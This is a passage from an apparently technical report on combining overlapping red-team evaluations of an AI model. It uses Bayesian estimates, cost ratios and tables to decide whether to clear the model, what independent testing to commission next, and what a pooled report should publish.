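If wrongly clearing the model is less than about 3.5 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, the decision-maker can clear it without knowing the overlap, because even 300 separate attempts are enough evidence. When the two mistakes are equally bad, for example, all four amounts of evidence lead to clearing it. If wrongly clearing it is more than about 1,850 times as bad, they should hold it back even if all 1,500 attempts were separate. The overlap affects the decision only between those two ratios, but most decisions about serious dangers probably fall there.

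At a ratio of 99, even a 1% chance of a shared miss uses up nearly all of the allowance, so no plausible amount of further testing with the same methods would justify clearing the model.

Counting every rate above the limit as equally bad is a simplification. A model with a rate of 0.51% is hardly more harmful than one with 0.49%, and a model with a rate of 5% is far worse than either. If someone can estimate the harm per hit and the number of attempts the model will face in use, it is better to average the harm over the whole posterior.

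### What to commission next

The decision-maker can also postpone the choice and ask for more evidence. The easiest evidence to get may be the missing lists of outputs and prompts. If they show that the existing attempts are worth at least 597 independent ones, then, leaving aside shared misses, the model passes the 5% rule without another test.

If a new evaluation is needed, its independence matters more than its size. At an error correlation of 0.4, a sixth evaluator of the same kind raises the effective number of evaluators only from 1.9 to 2.0. An equally precise evaluator whose errors are unrelated to the others' raises it to about 2.9.

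Those figures describe averages of estimates. The next table covers clean reports. It starts from the worst case, in which the first five evaluators' evidence is equivalent to only 300 attempts, and assumes that the sixth evaluator also finds no hits. The last column again uses a 50% starting probability and a 10% chance of a common cause. It assumes that an evaluator with its own methods is unaffected by that cause but has a 20% chance of missing the danger for unrelated reasons.

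| Sixth evaluation | Probability that the rate exceeds 0.5%, from the counts | Probability of danger, allowing for a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 9.1% |
| Grades the same 300 outputs with the same judge | 22% | 9.1% |
| Makes 300 attempts on new prompts, with the same judge and attack methods | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Makes 300 attempts on new prompts, with its own judge and attack methods | 4.9% | 2.0% |

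Only the last option brings both probabilities below 5%, and it does so however much the first five tests overlapped. One demonstrably separate test can therefore avoid a long argument about the old ones. The margin is thin, though. If the sixth evaluator found a single hit, the 4.9% would rise to about 20%, and the decision-maker would have to hold the model back or test further.

The best way to spend more money depends on the kind of overlap suspected. If the main worry is the shared judge, human experts could regrade the existing outputs and test the judge on known dangerous answers, which is likely to cost less than a new round of attacks. Neither step would reveal an attack that nobody has thought of. If that is the worry, the money should go to a team with different training, and the developer should not tell it what earlier teams tried until it has finished its own search.

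### What a pooled report should publish

A pooled report should include the inputs to its estimate, because the estimate is hard to check without them. It should also state clearly that it is pooled and list the reports it combines, so that nobody later pools it with one of them.

For the five evaluators in the overlap table, it might contain:

| Item | Entry for the five evaluators |
|---|---|
| Each input | Five posteriors of Beta(1, 301) from flat priors, with the hits and attempts for each prompt and the six features that define the rate |
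| Overlap table | 1,200 different outputs and 900 different prompts; A, C and D share judge J; E's staff and briefing unknown |
| Formula | Duplicate outputs removed, repeated prompts discounted at a correlation of 0.5, and a flat prior applied once |
| Main result | Worth about 1,000 attempts, with a 0.7% probability that the rate exceeds 0.5% |
| Range of assumptions | 0.2% if outputs from the same prompt are uncorrelated, 1.1% if they are perfectly correlated, 3.0% if E is left out, 4.9% if J detects nothing, and 22% if the human graders also miss half the hits |
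| Result without pooling | Each evaluator alone: upper bound 0.99%, with a 22% probability that the rate exceeds 0.5% |

Each figure in the range comes from changing one thing in the main calculation, except the last, which combines the failure of J with misses by the human graders. Readers can then see that the choice of correlation hardly matters here and that the reliability of the human graders matters a great deal. The report should also give the decision-maker's estimate of the chance of a shared miss, with reasons, because that chance can't be derived from the five posteriors.

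The unpooled results belong beside the main result, not in an appendix, because pooling accounts for the entire fall from 22% to 0.7%. A reader who rejects the analyst's view of the overlap can then use the 22% figure instead.
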